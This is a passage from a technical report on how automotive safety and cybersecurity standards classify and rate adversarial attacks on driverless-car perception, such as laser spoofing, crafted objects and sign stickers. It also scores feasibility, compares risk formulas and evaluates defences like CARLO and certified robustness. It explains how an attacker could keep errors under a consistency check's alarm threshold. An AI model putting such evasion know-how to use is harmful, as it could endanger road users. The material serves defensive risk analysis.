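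Pavlitska and colleagues show what a double analysis might look like, though their hazard analysis follows ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448. They analyze a camera network's lack of robustness as both a hazard and a threat. In the hazard analysis, a crafted input causes a misclassification and nobody can take over, and the safety goal is to make perception robust to manipulation. In the threat analysis, an attacker places a crafted object in the scene. They rate the feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs physical access, and the risk as high. They suggest robust training and detecting attacks as treatments, so better training could satisfy both analyses.

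Because ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, ISO 21448 would be a better partner for the threat analysis.

The definition of a performance insufficiency raises a more serious objection to division. A technical limit counts as one only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour "when activated by one or more triggering conditions". If an attack cannot be a triggering condition, and nothing else activates the weakness, then the detector has no functional insufficiency. ISO 21448 would not cover the weakness, and division would have the same result as exclusion.

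Engineers can treat a weakness that an attack exposes as what ISO calls a *potential* functional insufficiency and look for natural conditions with the same effect. If they find one in the places where the car will operate, ISO 21448 covers the weakness. If a thorough search finds none, the weakness is only a vulnerability, and the cybersecurity team should deal with it. Sensitivity to shifts calculated for PointPillars alone would probably go to that team, whereas sensitivity to mist would not.

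The result of such a search can change if the manufacturer moves the car to a different region. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that some perturbations may never appear in one environment but be common in another.

Shimizu and colleagues argued in 2021 that neither standard dealt with sensor attacks, because the preliminary ISO 21448 excluded security and ISO/SAE 21434 did not address specific threats. The second half of that argument seems too strong, because ISO/SAE 21434 describes a process for managing risk, which can cover an attack without naming it. In practice, though, a company's SOTIF and cybersecurity teams can still each leave the problem to the other. The SOTIF team might dismiss a failure as an attack, while the cybersecurity team regards the detector's accuracy as someone else's job.

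Other authors also warn against working on safety and security separately. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls security an important prerequisite for system safety. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* argues that a safety case (the argument that a system is acceptably safe) is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores the impact of security.

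Dividing cases between the standards still fits the text best, because it respects the scope clause, takes account of the row on AI algorithms, and explains why identical point clouds can fall under different standards. On this reading, an attack is not a triggering condition under ISO 21448, though the physical state it produces, such as mist in front of a car, can be one when it arises without an attacker.

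### Interference and reflections

A deliberate action can cause interference without being an attack, as when a driver takes a LiDAR-equipped car onto the road and its stray pulses reach another car's sensor. ISO's table lists other road users and electromagnetic interference under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also lists such interference as a triggering condition, along with glare and unusual road users. A manufacturer may have to use both standards, ISO 26262 for interference that makes the receiver malfunction and ISO 21448 for false points from a receiver that works as designed. If someone modified a LiDAR to jam other cars, ISO/SAE 21434 would cover the attack.

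A tanker lorry's polished steel tank can reflect laser pulses much as the mirrors did in Yahia and colleagues' tests. The owner polished the tank on purpose, but not to mislead a detector. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) lists poor-quality reflections and bad weather as possible sources of triggering events, the term used in the preliminary version of ISO 21448. The lorry therefore falls under that standard. The upright mirror in the tests is an attack because someone uses it to mislead the vehicle's perception.

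### Tape, pranks and damaged signs

Dirt on the LiDAR's window is part of ordinary driving, and ISO mentions a sensor blocked by ice as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour. An attacker's tape blocks the same pulses, but the attacker has altered the vehicle to cause harm, so ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard that fits best. There is some doubt about whether it applies, because the tape involves no electronics or data.

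An owner might also tape over a cracked window to keep out water. Because this alteration is deliberate, it does not count as misuse, but whether it clearly violates the intended use depends on what the manufacturer told the owner. The 2021 draft gave the example of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. Ice alone would justify fitting a check that recognises a blocked sensor, and such a check could help in all these cases.

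Pranks are harder to classify. Suppose someone straps an inflatable figure to a friend's parked car as a joke, and a passing driverless car fails to recognise the parked car as a car. If the joker never thought about driverless cars, the figure is part of the surroundings, and ISO 21448 applies. If the joker wanted to confuse a driverless car without expecting anyone to get hurt, the standard's exclusion of harmful intent would not apply, but its exclusions of feature abuse and cybersecurity threats might. Because people play pranks without knowing anything about detectors, a cautious manufacturer would treat unusual objects on cars as foreseeable under ISO 21448, whatever the joker wanted.

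Graffiti on a stop sign raises the same issue for cameras. A vandal who sprays a name on the sign has damaged passive infrastructure, which ISO's table covers under ISO 21448, but someone who designs stickers to make a network misread the sign is attacking the network.

An attack can also combine with natural conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an adversarially altered stop sign by itself, in severe sun glare, and in fog and low light. The altered sign alone made detection erratic. With glare added, even small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. ISO allows for several conditions triggering a reaction together, but the glare falls under ISO 21448 and the alteration under ISO/SAE 21434, so analysing each separately could miss the combination. A map that records the stop sign would help against both graffiti and adversarial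 stickers in any light.

### Copied patterns and test inputs

An attacker could use a hose to imitate the spray from a lorry. The detector's weakness in spray already falls under ISO 21448, and the attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434. The manufacturer might have accepted the remaining risk from spray because such dense spray is rare. That reasoning would not justify accepting the risk of an attack, because an attacker can produce the spray every evening at the same junction.

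Like an attacker, a test engineer who calculates an adversarial example is trying to make the detector fail, but the engineer poses no threat. ISO 21448 lists the "injection of potential triggering conditions" among its verification methods, so the test fits within the standard. The 2019 version had a term for such inputs, "erroneous pattern", which it defined as an input that can trigger unintended behaviour. The 2022 edition no longer includes the term.

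Yan and Yin suggest simulating bad weather and sensor failures with universal adversarial examples, which fool a network on many different inputs. This could help find weaknesses with little effort, but they do not test how closely the simulated disturbances resemble real ones. A failure on such an input reveals a potential triggering condition, and engineers would have to find a similar disturbance in traffic to show that it is an actual one.

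### Classifying the cases

The table shows how the division applies to the five causes of the missed car and to the cases above. The last column rates how uncertain it is which standard applies, not how dangerous each cause or case is.

| Cause | Mechanism | Intent | Governing standard | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken receiver circuit | The LiDAR registers no echoes from straight ahead | None | ISO 26262 | Very low |
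| Programming error | Software deletes valid points | None | ISO 26262 | Very low |
| Spray from a lorry | Droplets scatter the laser light | None | ISO 21448 | Very low |
| Roadside laser | False echoes change the measured distances | Harm | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack; ISO 21448 for any weakness that ordinary interference also exposes | Low |
| Crafted object beside the car | The sensor measures correctly, but the detector's score is too low | Harm | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack; ISO 21448 for the weakness if it has a natural trigger | High |
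| Another car's LiDAR | Stray pulses create false points | None | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | Low |
| Mirrored lorry | Reflections put points in the wrong place | None towards the detector | ISO 21448 | Low |
| Dirt on the sensor | Pulses cannot pass through part of the window | None | ISO 21448 | Low |
| Attacker's tape on the sensor | Pulses cannot pass through part of the window | Harm | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack; ISO 21448 for poor handling of a blocked window | Moderate |
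| Prank object | An unusual outline lowers the detector's score | Amusement | ISO 21448, unless the joker aimed at the detector | High |
| Graffiti on a sign | The camera network misreads the sign | Damage to the sign only | ISO 21448 | Low |
| Calculated stickers on a sign | The camera network misreads the sign | Harm | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack; ISO 21448 for the weakness if it has a natural trigger | High |
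| Attacker's imitation of spray | Droplets scatter the laser light | Harm | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack; ISO 21448 for the weakness | Low |
| Test engineer's adversarial example | A program changes recorded points | Finding weaknesses | ISO 21448, as a test | Low |

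## How ISO/SAE 21434 rates and treats an attack on perception

Once a manufacturer has assigned the roadside laser and the crafted object to ISO/SAE 21434, its engineers must assess how serious each attack is and decide how to treat it, using a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The TARA gives each threat a risk value from 1 to 5, which depends on how much harm the attack could do and how easy it would be, but not on how often anyone has tried it.

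### Assets, threats and attack paths

ISO/SAE 21434 defines an *asset* as an "object that has value, or contributes to value". An asset has properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. A *damage scenario* is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. A *threat scenario* is something that could compromise an asset's properties and lead to a damage scenario. An *attack path* is the set of deliberate actions that realises the threat scenario.

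For the driverless car that hits a stopped one, an engineer might fill in these terms as follows:

| | Roadside laser | Crafted object |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and property | Integrity of the measured distances | Integrity of the detector's list of boxes |
| Threat scenario | False echoes scatter the stopped car's points | The object lowers the stopped car's score below the threshold |
| Attack path | Buy the same LiDAR, build a laser that tracks it, set up beside the road and fire | Find a shape that works, make it and place it by the stopped car |
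| Damage scenario | The driverless car hits the stopped car | The driverless car hits the stopped car |

ISO/SAE 21434 also defines a *weakness* as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour" and a *vulnerability* as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. Neither definition requires a natural triggering condition, so a detector's sensitivity to one calculated pattern is a vulnerability even if the pattern never occurs in traffic.

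### Attacks that never touch the electronics

*What Would Trojans Do?*, a 2023 study of attacks on driverless cars' sensors, uses the term "cyber-level" only for attackers who can access a sensor's raw data packets. It treats laser spoofing and adversarial objects separately, as attacks through physical channels. Under that definition, a cybersecurity standard might seem not to apply to an adversarial object such as a box placed beside a parked car.

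ISO/SAE 21434 defines its scope differently. It applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, "including their components and interfaces". This limits what the manufacturer has to protect, but not how an attacker may reach it. The standard sets no requirements for things outside the vehicle, such as a company's servers or a cardboard box, but the car's response to the box is in scope.

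In *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, Berdich and Groza present a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for an emergency braking system. It includes an attack path in which someone manipulates the information that sensors collect from the environment. They rate the feasibility of this path as at least medium.

It is less clear which property the box compromises. The laser corrupts the measured distances, which is plainly a loss of integrity. With the box, every measurement is correct and the software processes it as usual. If integrity only means that nobody has altered the data, the box compromises nothing. But ISO/SAE 21434 defines a cybersecurity property broadly, as an "attribute that can be worth protecting", and gives integrity only as an example. A manufacturer can therefore choose to protect the correctness of the list of bounding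 boxes, as Pavlitska and colleagues do for a camera network's outputs.

The standard's text therefore covers both attacks, though it covers the laser more clearly than the box. A new edition is unlikely to change this soon. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) reported that the working group had decided to keep the scope and clarify how items relate to external systems. He expected the work to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

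### Rating the impact

Engineers rate each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety criteria come from ISO 26262 (*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, 2026), so the four levels correspond to severity classes S0 to S3. For example, a very low-speed collision with light injuries is moderate, while a collision that could kill people is severe.

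ISO 26262 also gives each driving situation an exposure rating, but an attacker can choose the situation, so the engineer should consider the worst place where the attack would work. Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR at 60 kilometres an hour, which makes "severe" a reasonable rating for the laser. The object could stand beside a broken-down car on a fast road, so it gets the same rating here.

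For emergency braking, Berdich and Groza rate false data as severe but missing data as only moderate, because the car can warn the driver that the function has stopped working. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so losing the LiDAR could be severe unless the car can stop safely without it.

### Rating the feasibility

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the manufacturer chooses how to rate the feasibility of an attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes three example methods from an annex. One uses a general scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and another considers only whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby or by physical access. The third adds up scores for the elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. A lower total means the attack is more feasible.

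Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) published a version of this scale in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of attacks on cameras. Their scale has these scores:

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | None 0, partial 5, full 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
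| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics.

The table applies their scale to the running example. The object has two attack paths, since the attacker could calculate a shape from a copy of the detector or use something awkward that is already at hand.

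| | Laser | Calculated object | Everyday object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 21 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low | High |

These scores are judgements, some better supported than others. Sato and colleagues needed purpose-built equipment but did not need to know how the detector worked. They also needed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Rating that window of opportunity "easy" gives a total of 14 points, while "unlimited" would give 13 and raise the feasibility to high. Including time could reduce the rating to low, which would take six more points.

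The everyday object has the least certain rating. Li and colleagues found in simulation that randomly chosen objects hid most of the pedestrians who carried them, but they did not test cars. If ordinary objects rarely hide a car, the low effort does not matter, because feasibility means the ease of carrying out the attack successfully. If they often do, people will also leave such objects beside cars without intending an attack, and the weakness belongs under ISO 21448 as well.

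### Risk value and treatment

The next step combines impact and feasibility into the risk value. Kühr and colleagues number the levels of impact $I$ and feasibility $F$ from 1 to 4 and calculate

$$R = \max\!\left(1,\ \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{5\,I\,F}{16}\right)\right).$$

This version of the formula reproduces their risk matrix, whereas the printed one has a misplaced bracket and would give only 1 or 5. The laser attack, with severe impact and medium feasibility, gets $5 \times 4 \times 3/16 = 3.75$, which rounds to 4. The calculated object gets 3 and the everyday object gets 5. When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility, so the crafted-object threat as a whole gets 5.

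Berdich and Groza use $R = 1 + I \times F$, with levels of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for impact ($I$) and feasibility ($F$). This also gives the laser attack a risk value of 4. But for moderate impact and low feasibility, their formula gives 2 and the other gives 1. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard, agree on every impact and feasibility rating, and still report different risk values.

The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the laser risk by keeping driverless cars off fast roads, reduce it with technical defences, or share it with an insurer. It could also retain the risk on the grounds that the attack equipment is expensive. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that a manufacturer that retains a risk because of such an assumption must record its reasoning as a *cybersecurity claim*, which it can then monitor. If the equipment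 became cheap, the claim would no longer hold.

### Three measures of likelihood

Each of the three standards has its own way of dealing with likelihood:

| Standard | Measure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Exposure | How often a vehicle is in a driving situation | Traffic data and judgement |
| ISO 21448 | Rate of hazardous behaviour | How often the system behaves dangerously in use | Road tests, recordings and simulation |
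| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack feasibility | How easily someone could carry out an attack | Scores for the effort required |

Berdich and Groza point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not express attack feasibility as a probability, although other researchers have assigned numbers to it, such as 0.9 to 1 for "high". Those numbers are hard to defend because how often people attack depends on their motives. Dropping a brick from a motorway bridge is easy, for example, but hardly anyone does it on a given day. According to UL's *Threat analyses and risk assessment in practice*, ISO/SAE 21434 ignores the intruder's possible motivation.

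A manufacturer might hope to fill this gap with driving data. Suppose that its fleet has covered 100 million kilometres without an attack. By the zero-failure bound, this is good evidence that there were fewer than about three attacks per 100 million kilometres in that period. But let $a$ be the number of attempts per kilometre and $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The rate of successful attacks is

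$$\lambda = a\,p.$$

If $a$ is zero, $\lambda$ is zero for any value of $p$, so a car that would resist every attack has the same clean record as one that would fail every time.

The past value of $a$ also does not limit its future value. An attacker can choose a junction that 200 driverless cars pass every evening and make more attempts in one night than the whole fleet has ever faced. Penetration testing, in which engineers imitate real attacks, avoids this problem by fixing the number of attempts and measuring $p$, but the result applies only to the attacks that the testers thought of.

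### How ratings age

A feasibility rating depends on the tools available at the time, so it can change even if the car does not. When Cao and colleagues attacked Baidu's software in 2019, they needed full knowledge of the detector, which scores 11 points. With the other scores for the laser unchanged, the total is $6 + 11 + 1 + 7 = 25$, or very low feasibility. A year later, Sun and colleagues fooled three detectors without that knowledge, which removes the 11 points and makes the feasibility medium. If someone sold a suitable laser ready-made, the equipment score would drop from 7 to 4 and the feasibility would become high.

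The scale also does not measure how powerful an attack is. The increase from about 200 injected points to more than 6,000 on the same model of LiDAR changed none of the five factors, but it matters a great deal to a defence that assumes an attacker can inject only a few points.

New sensor hardware can also make attacks harder. Random pulse timing, for example, made it harder to inject chosen shapes into the LiDAR's point cloud. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for monitoring after release, citing new attack technologies as one reason. A manufacturer would have to repeat the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) when either the attackers' tools or its own sensors change.

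### Two sets of ratings

Kühr and colleagues rated 38 published attacks on camera systems, although their text gives the number as 35. They rated thirteen as low risk (1 or 2), twelve as medium (3) and thirteen as high (4 or 5). Only four received a 5, all of which used light. Two projected images, one aimed a laser at objects such as traffic lights, and one dazzled the camera with infrared.

Many of the low-risk attacks used printed patterns or specially made objects. They could have had major or severe effects, but most required full knowledge of the network, which lowered their feasibility. The calculated object in the worked example has low feasibility for the same reason.

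Some of these ratings depend on unusual choices. Kühr and colleagues replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack, though it may also work from farther away. They also gave remote attacks 10 points, the same as attacks from within 10 centimetres, because a remote attacker would first have to break into the car's software. By contrast, the method based only on the attacker's location rates an attack as more feasible the more remotely someone can carry it out, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains.

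In their April 2026 method, Pavlitska and colleagues started from the limitations of neural networks rather than from published attacks. They considered poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each, they looked for both an accidental hazard and a deliberate threat. For example, a network that generalises poorly could miss an unfamiliar object that it encounters by chance or one that an attacker puts in front of the car.

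They rated five of their nine threats as high risk, three as medium and one as low. All three threats based on a lack of robustness were high risk: a crafted object in the scene, a sticker on a vehicle, and manipulated images in the training data. The low-risk threat was a delay in passing the network's output to the planner, which they would accept and monitor.

The paper presents its ratings as subjective judgements, and one of them shows how easily a rating can assume that a defence is already in place. The paper rates an attack with an implausible object as low feasibility because the car could detect it "if monitored". But monitoring is itself a defence, which a car may not have. An engineer should rate the attack first without the defence and then with it.

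### Checking for impossible cars

Sun and colleagues developed a defence, CARLO, against lasers that create false cars. A real car blocks laser beams, so most of the space inside its box should be hidden from the sensor. A false car made of 60 scattered points lets most beams through. For each box $B$ that the detector reports, CARLO divides the space into cells 25 centimetres across and calculates the share that the beams have crossed:

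$$f_B = \frac{\text{number of free cells in } B}{\text{number of cells in } B}.$$

The values for real and false cars did not overlap, even after allowing for errors in the boxes. But the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as a full turn of the KITTI sensor. CARLO therefore starts with a quicker test, which measures how many of the points in the box's direction lie behind it, and calculates $f_B$ only in doubtful cases. This reduced the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

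CARLO cut the mean attack success rate from around 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. At least 99.5 per cent of the boxes it rejected were false. The rest were real cars at least 40 metres away. Sun and colleagues say these would not affect the vehicle's immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs more than 40 metres to stop.

They also built a detector that first processes the scene from the sensor's own viewpoint, where gaps in a car are easier to detect, and scores each point by how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. A second network then uses these scores to find the boxes. The attack succeeded against this design only 2.3 per cent of the time. Two existing designs that combined the same viewpoint with a view from above were as vulnerable as PointPillars, because they relied mostly on the view from above.

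Adding false cars to the training data helped much less. It lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent for PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent for PointRCNN, and both detectors became more than 10 per cent worse at detecting partly hidden real cars. During ordinary training, the attack became more successful as the detectors became more accurate, so good benchmark results are not evidence of resistance to this attack.

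CARLO withstood an attack that tried to evade it by shrinking the false car's box. Later lasers are a bigger problem because they can exceed the 200 false points that Sun and colleagues assumed as the maximum. A false car made of several thousand points would leave as little free space in its box as a real one, so CARLO would probably accept it. CARLO also can't detect an attack that uses a laser to hide a car, because it checks only the boxes that the detector has reported. The shadow check that You and colleagues tried looks for hidden cars, but it raised too many false alarms to be useful.

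### Checking consistency over time

A car can also compare each measurement with what it expects from other signals. For example, it can predict the distance to an obstacle from its own speed and the radar's readings. Berdich and Groza tested such a check in a simulation of emergency braking. With $y_k$ for the reported value at step $k$ and $y'_k$ for the predicted one, the software keeps a running sum,

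$$S_k = \max\big(0,\ S_{k-1} + |y_k - y'_k| - b\big),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ prevents ordinary errors from adding up.

An attacker who knows these settings can add a constant error of $b + \tau/n$. Each step then increases the sum by only $\tau/n$, so there is no alarm for $n$ steps. For distances, Berdich and Groza set both $b$ and $\tau$ to 2 metres and $n$ to 25, which allows an error of 2.08 metres.

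They tried this and two other patterns of undetected error as a car approached a child crossing the road. With false distances, the car still stopped with 2.0 to 4.6 metres to spare. When they altered the braking command instead, the car hit the child at 23 to 48 kilometres an hour. The allowance for that signal was 6 metres per second squared, more than half of full braking. A consistency check limits how large an undetected error can be, but the limit may still be too high to prevent a crash.

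The simulated attackers had access to the car's internal network. A similar check could catch a laser that makes an obstacle suddenly jump or vanish. It would be less useful if the obstacle never appeared, and in the tests by Sato and colleagues the laser was already hiding the pedestrian at 60 to 70 metres.

### Adding sensors

If a vehicle has a camera as well as a LiDAR, the attacker may have to fool both. For the laser attack, that could require several experts (8 points instead of 6) and several pieces of bespoke equipment (9 instead of 7). The total would then rise from 14 to 18. Both totals fall in the medium range for attack feasibility, so the risk value would stay at 4 even though the second sensor makes the attack harder.

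Kühr and colleagues gave the lowest risk value to an attack on software that combines camera and LiDAR data, because it required so much specialised skill. But they rated a third of the camera attacks as high risk. They also mention that specially shaped objects could confuse cameras and LiDARs at the same time, so an attacker would need only one object instead of two devices.

### Proving that an attack will fail

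Tests can show only that the attacks someone tried did not work. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output. One way to obtain it is to divide the LiDAR's laser pulses into $G$ groups by their order of firing, run the detector separately on the points from each group, and report a car if at least $h$ groups detect it. Suppose that $n$ groups detect the stopped car without an attack. Each point that an attacker removes, or moves along its ray, affects only one group. After $t$ such changes, at least $n - t$ groups still detect the car, so it stays in the output whenever

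$$t \le n - h.$$

If 90 of 100 groups detect the car and only 50 need to, an attacker cannot hide it with any choice of 40 points, even if they know everything about the detector.

But each group contains only a hundredth of the points. A nearby car with 2,000 points leaves about 20 per group, while a car at 38 metres with 60 points averages less than one per group, so few groups would detect it and the guarantee would no longer hold. The detector would also have to run 100 times per scan. Using fewer groups leaves more points in each but reduces the number of changes the proof can cover.

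A guarantee of this size would cover the sparsest attacks on a nearby car, but not the frustum attack, which needs several hundred points, or a laser attack that removes thousands of points.

### One defence, two kinds of evidence

CARLO can serve two purposes in the same car. Under ISO 21448 it is a modification of the function that removes false detections, and it did remove some with no attacker involved, such as a flower bed that the detector had taken for a car. Under ISO/SAE 21434 it is a *cybersecurity control*, which means a measure that modifies risk. The manufacturer needs different evidence for each:

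| | Modification under ISO 21448 | Control under ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended improvement | Less frequent hazardous behaviour in traffic | Lower risk from an attack |
| Suitable tests | Representative recordings and road tests | Attacks by people who know about the defence |
| Evidence against it | It often rejects real cars | One easy attack path still works |
| Monitoring after release | New triggering conditions | New attack tools and methods |

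The most important result for ISO 21448 may be that 0.5 per cent of the rejected boxes were real cars. The manufacturer would need enough independent recordings to show that these mistakes are acceptably rare, including in rain and at motorway speeds. It would also have to repeat its analysis for the modified system, because a check that deletes boxes creates a new way for the system to miss a car.

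For ISO/SAE 21434, the 5.5 per cent of attacks that still succeeded matter more. If each attempt had an independent 5.5 per cent chance, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 13 tries:

$$1 - 0.945^{13} \approx 0.52.$$

At ten scans a second, that takes little more than a second. But if the car also waits for three consecutive detections before it brakes, the chance of success in any three consecutive scans falls to $0.055^3$, or about 1 in 6,000. ISO/SAE calls such layering *defence in depth*. The 1 in 6,000 estimate is optimistic, because consecutive scans are similar and an attack that works on one will often work on the next. Engineers would have to test both defences together against a continuous attack.

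ISO and SAE have been working on a way to specify how strong a control should be. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes a *targeted attack feasibility*, the rating that a manufacturer wants an attack to have once the controls are in place. For instance, a carmaker could require its LiDAR supplier to reduce the feasibility of the laser attack from medium to very low, which would lower the risk value from 4 to 1. The supplier would then have to show that the attack had become that much harder, which it could not do by driving any number of kilometres without incident.

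## Adversarial robustness in AI-specific standards and vehicle regulation

Under the three standards, a manufacturer has to split the work of handling a deliberate perturbation between its safety and cybersecurity teams. Standards bodies have since written documents specifically for AI in vehicles and for automated driving, and regulators have made cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. Any of these documents or regulations could have combined the safety and cybersecurity work, or required manufacturers to test their detectors against adversarial point clouds.

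### ISO/PAS 8800 and output insufficiencies

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI in the safety-related systems of road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full international standard. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". An AI element can be a trained model or the larger system that contains it. In the car that hit a stopped one, the detector is an AI element, and the omission of the stopped car from its list of boxes is an output insufficiency.

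ISO adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. A faulty processor that corrupts the detector's calculations therefore falls under the adapted ISO 26262, while a detector that overlooks dark cars falls under the extended ISO 21448. ISO does not similarly adapt or extend ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. It explains how the specification relates to five other publications on AI safety, none of which is a cybersecurity standard.

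The specification also has a causal model for tracing an insufficiency to its root. UL Solutions, a safety-testing company, illustrates it with a training set that lacks a certain kind of animal because nobody specified that the set should include it. When such an animal walks onto the road, the trained model misses it. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, and it reveals an insufficiency of specification. The same causal chain would apply to an awkwardly shaped box that someone happened to leave beside a parked car.

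It is less clear whether the chain applies to a box placed to fool the detector. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, but the published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not, so an output insufficiency arguably counts whatever its cause. However, ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards. If the ISO 21448 analysis excludes attackers, the team that develops the detector will receive no requirement about them from it. The argument against coverage seems stronger, because ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the concepts of ISO 21448 and offers no replacement for its scope.

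None of the clause or annex headings in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions adversarial inputs, attacks or cybersecurity. The closest headings, in the August 2024 ISO draft's annex on development measures, are for robust learning, data augmentation and out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those in the training set). *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article from Automotive IQ, describes the specification as emphasising robust cybersecurity measures. "Emphasising" is probably too strong, because any such advice must be in a clause on another subject.

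### What counts as robustness

Pavlitska and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 treats robustness as a property of the model, along with generalisation, reliability and predictability, and that it recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation. These recommendations could lead a supplier to test against attacks, but the supplier could instead add random noise to recorded point clouds, delete some points at random and report that the detector is robust. As with the toy detector, such a test can miss a weakness that an attacker would find.

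How an attack is handled under ISO/PAS 8800 depends largely on what the developers say the detector should cope with. Abbaspour and colleagues list the starting points that the standard recommends for deriving AI safety requirements, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, functional insufficiencies found during operation, and a definition of the input space. If that definition covers only traffic, weather and ordinary sensor noise, a point cloud scrambled by a roadside laser lies outside it. The developers might then add a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, which could detect the scrambled point cloud even if nobody had considered attackers. It would be less likely to detect an attack that places a box in the scene, since such a scene looks much like any other.

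If the monitor were a neural network, ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to it too, because the guidance covers AI used as a safety mechanism. The manufacturer would then have to show that the monitor doesn't reject too many ordinary scenes. You et al. tried a shadow check that failed because it did.

Even if the specification had included a clause on adversarial testing, it probably would not have set a pass threshold. ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly. The specification concentrates on how a manufacturer should argue that its own system is safe, so two manufacturers could follow it and run quite different robustness tests.

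### A full standard in preparation

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned two preliminary projects for a revised specification, and on 7 October 2026 registered two parts of a full international standard instead. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, and adversarial tests would naturally belong there.

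The scope of the new series no longer lists output insufficiencies and the two kinds of error, and refers only to undesired behaviour "due to AI errors". The definitions in Part 1 will determine whether a missed detection caused by an attacker is an AI error. The committee could settle this by adding one note to the definition of AI error, but both projects are at the earliest stage of the work programme.

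The second edition of ISO 21448 will probably not address adversarial attacks on LiDAR perception. ISO's catalogue entry for it, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse from the scope.

### Other standards for AI and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800 draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report for all industries. The report covers malicious inputs in a section on resilience to adversarial inputs, which is also listed in the contents of a matching document from BIS, the Indian standards body. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements.

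ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' version of the report, may have dropped this material. ISO says it adapts the report's framework on safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in development tools, and redundant architectures. Resilience to attack could count as a safety property, but it isn't named in this list.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems. According to ISO, Annex B of the specification applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so a manufacturer that uses the annex for a detector starts from the same adapted versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

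UL 4600, the American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, comes closer. Besides the malicious physical acts already mentioned, it explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a problem of neural networks, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out. It also requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A manufacturer that follows the standard would find it hard to leave the crafted object out of its safety case. The manufacturer could still address the problem without testing the detector against attacks, for example by arguing that the radar would detect the stopped car.

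Pavlitska and colleagues compared which limitations of neural networks are covered by nine standards and laws, and concluded that the nine together do not fully cover these limitations. In their comparison, ISO/SAE 21434 covers only robustness. This fits how the standards divide their scope, since a network's failure to recognise an unfamiliar object becomes a security problem only when an attacker can exploit it.

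### UN Regulation No. 155

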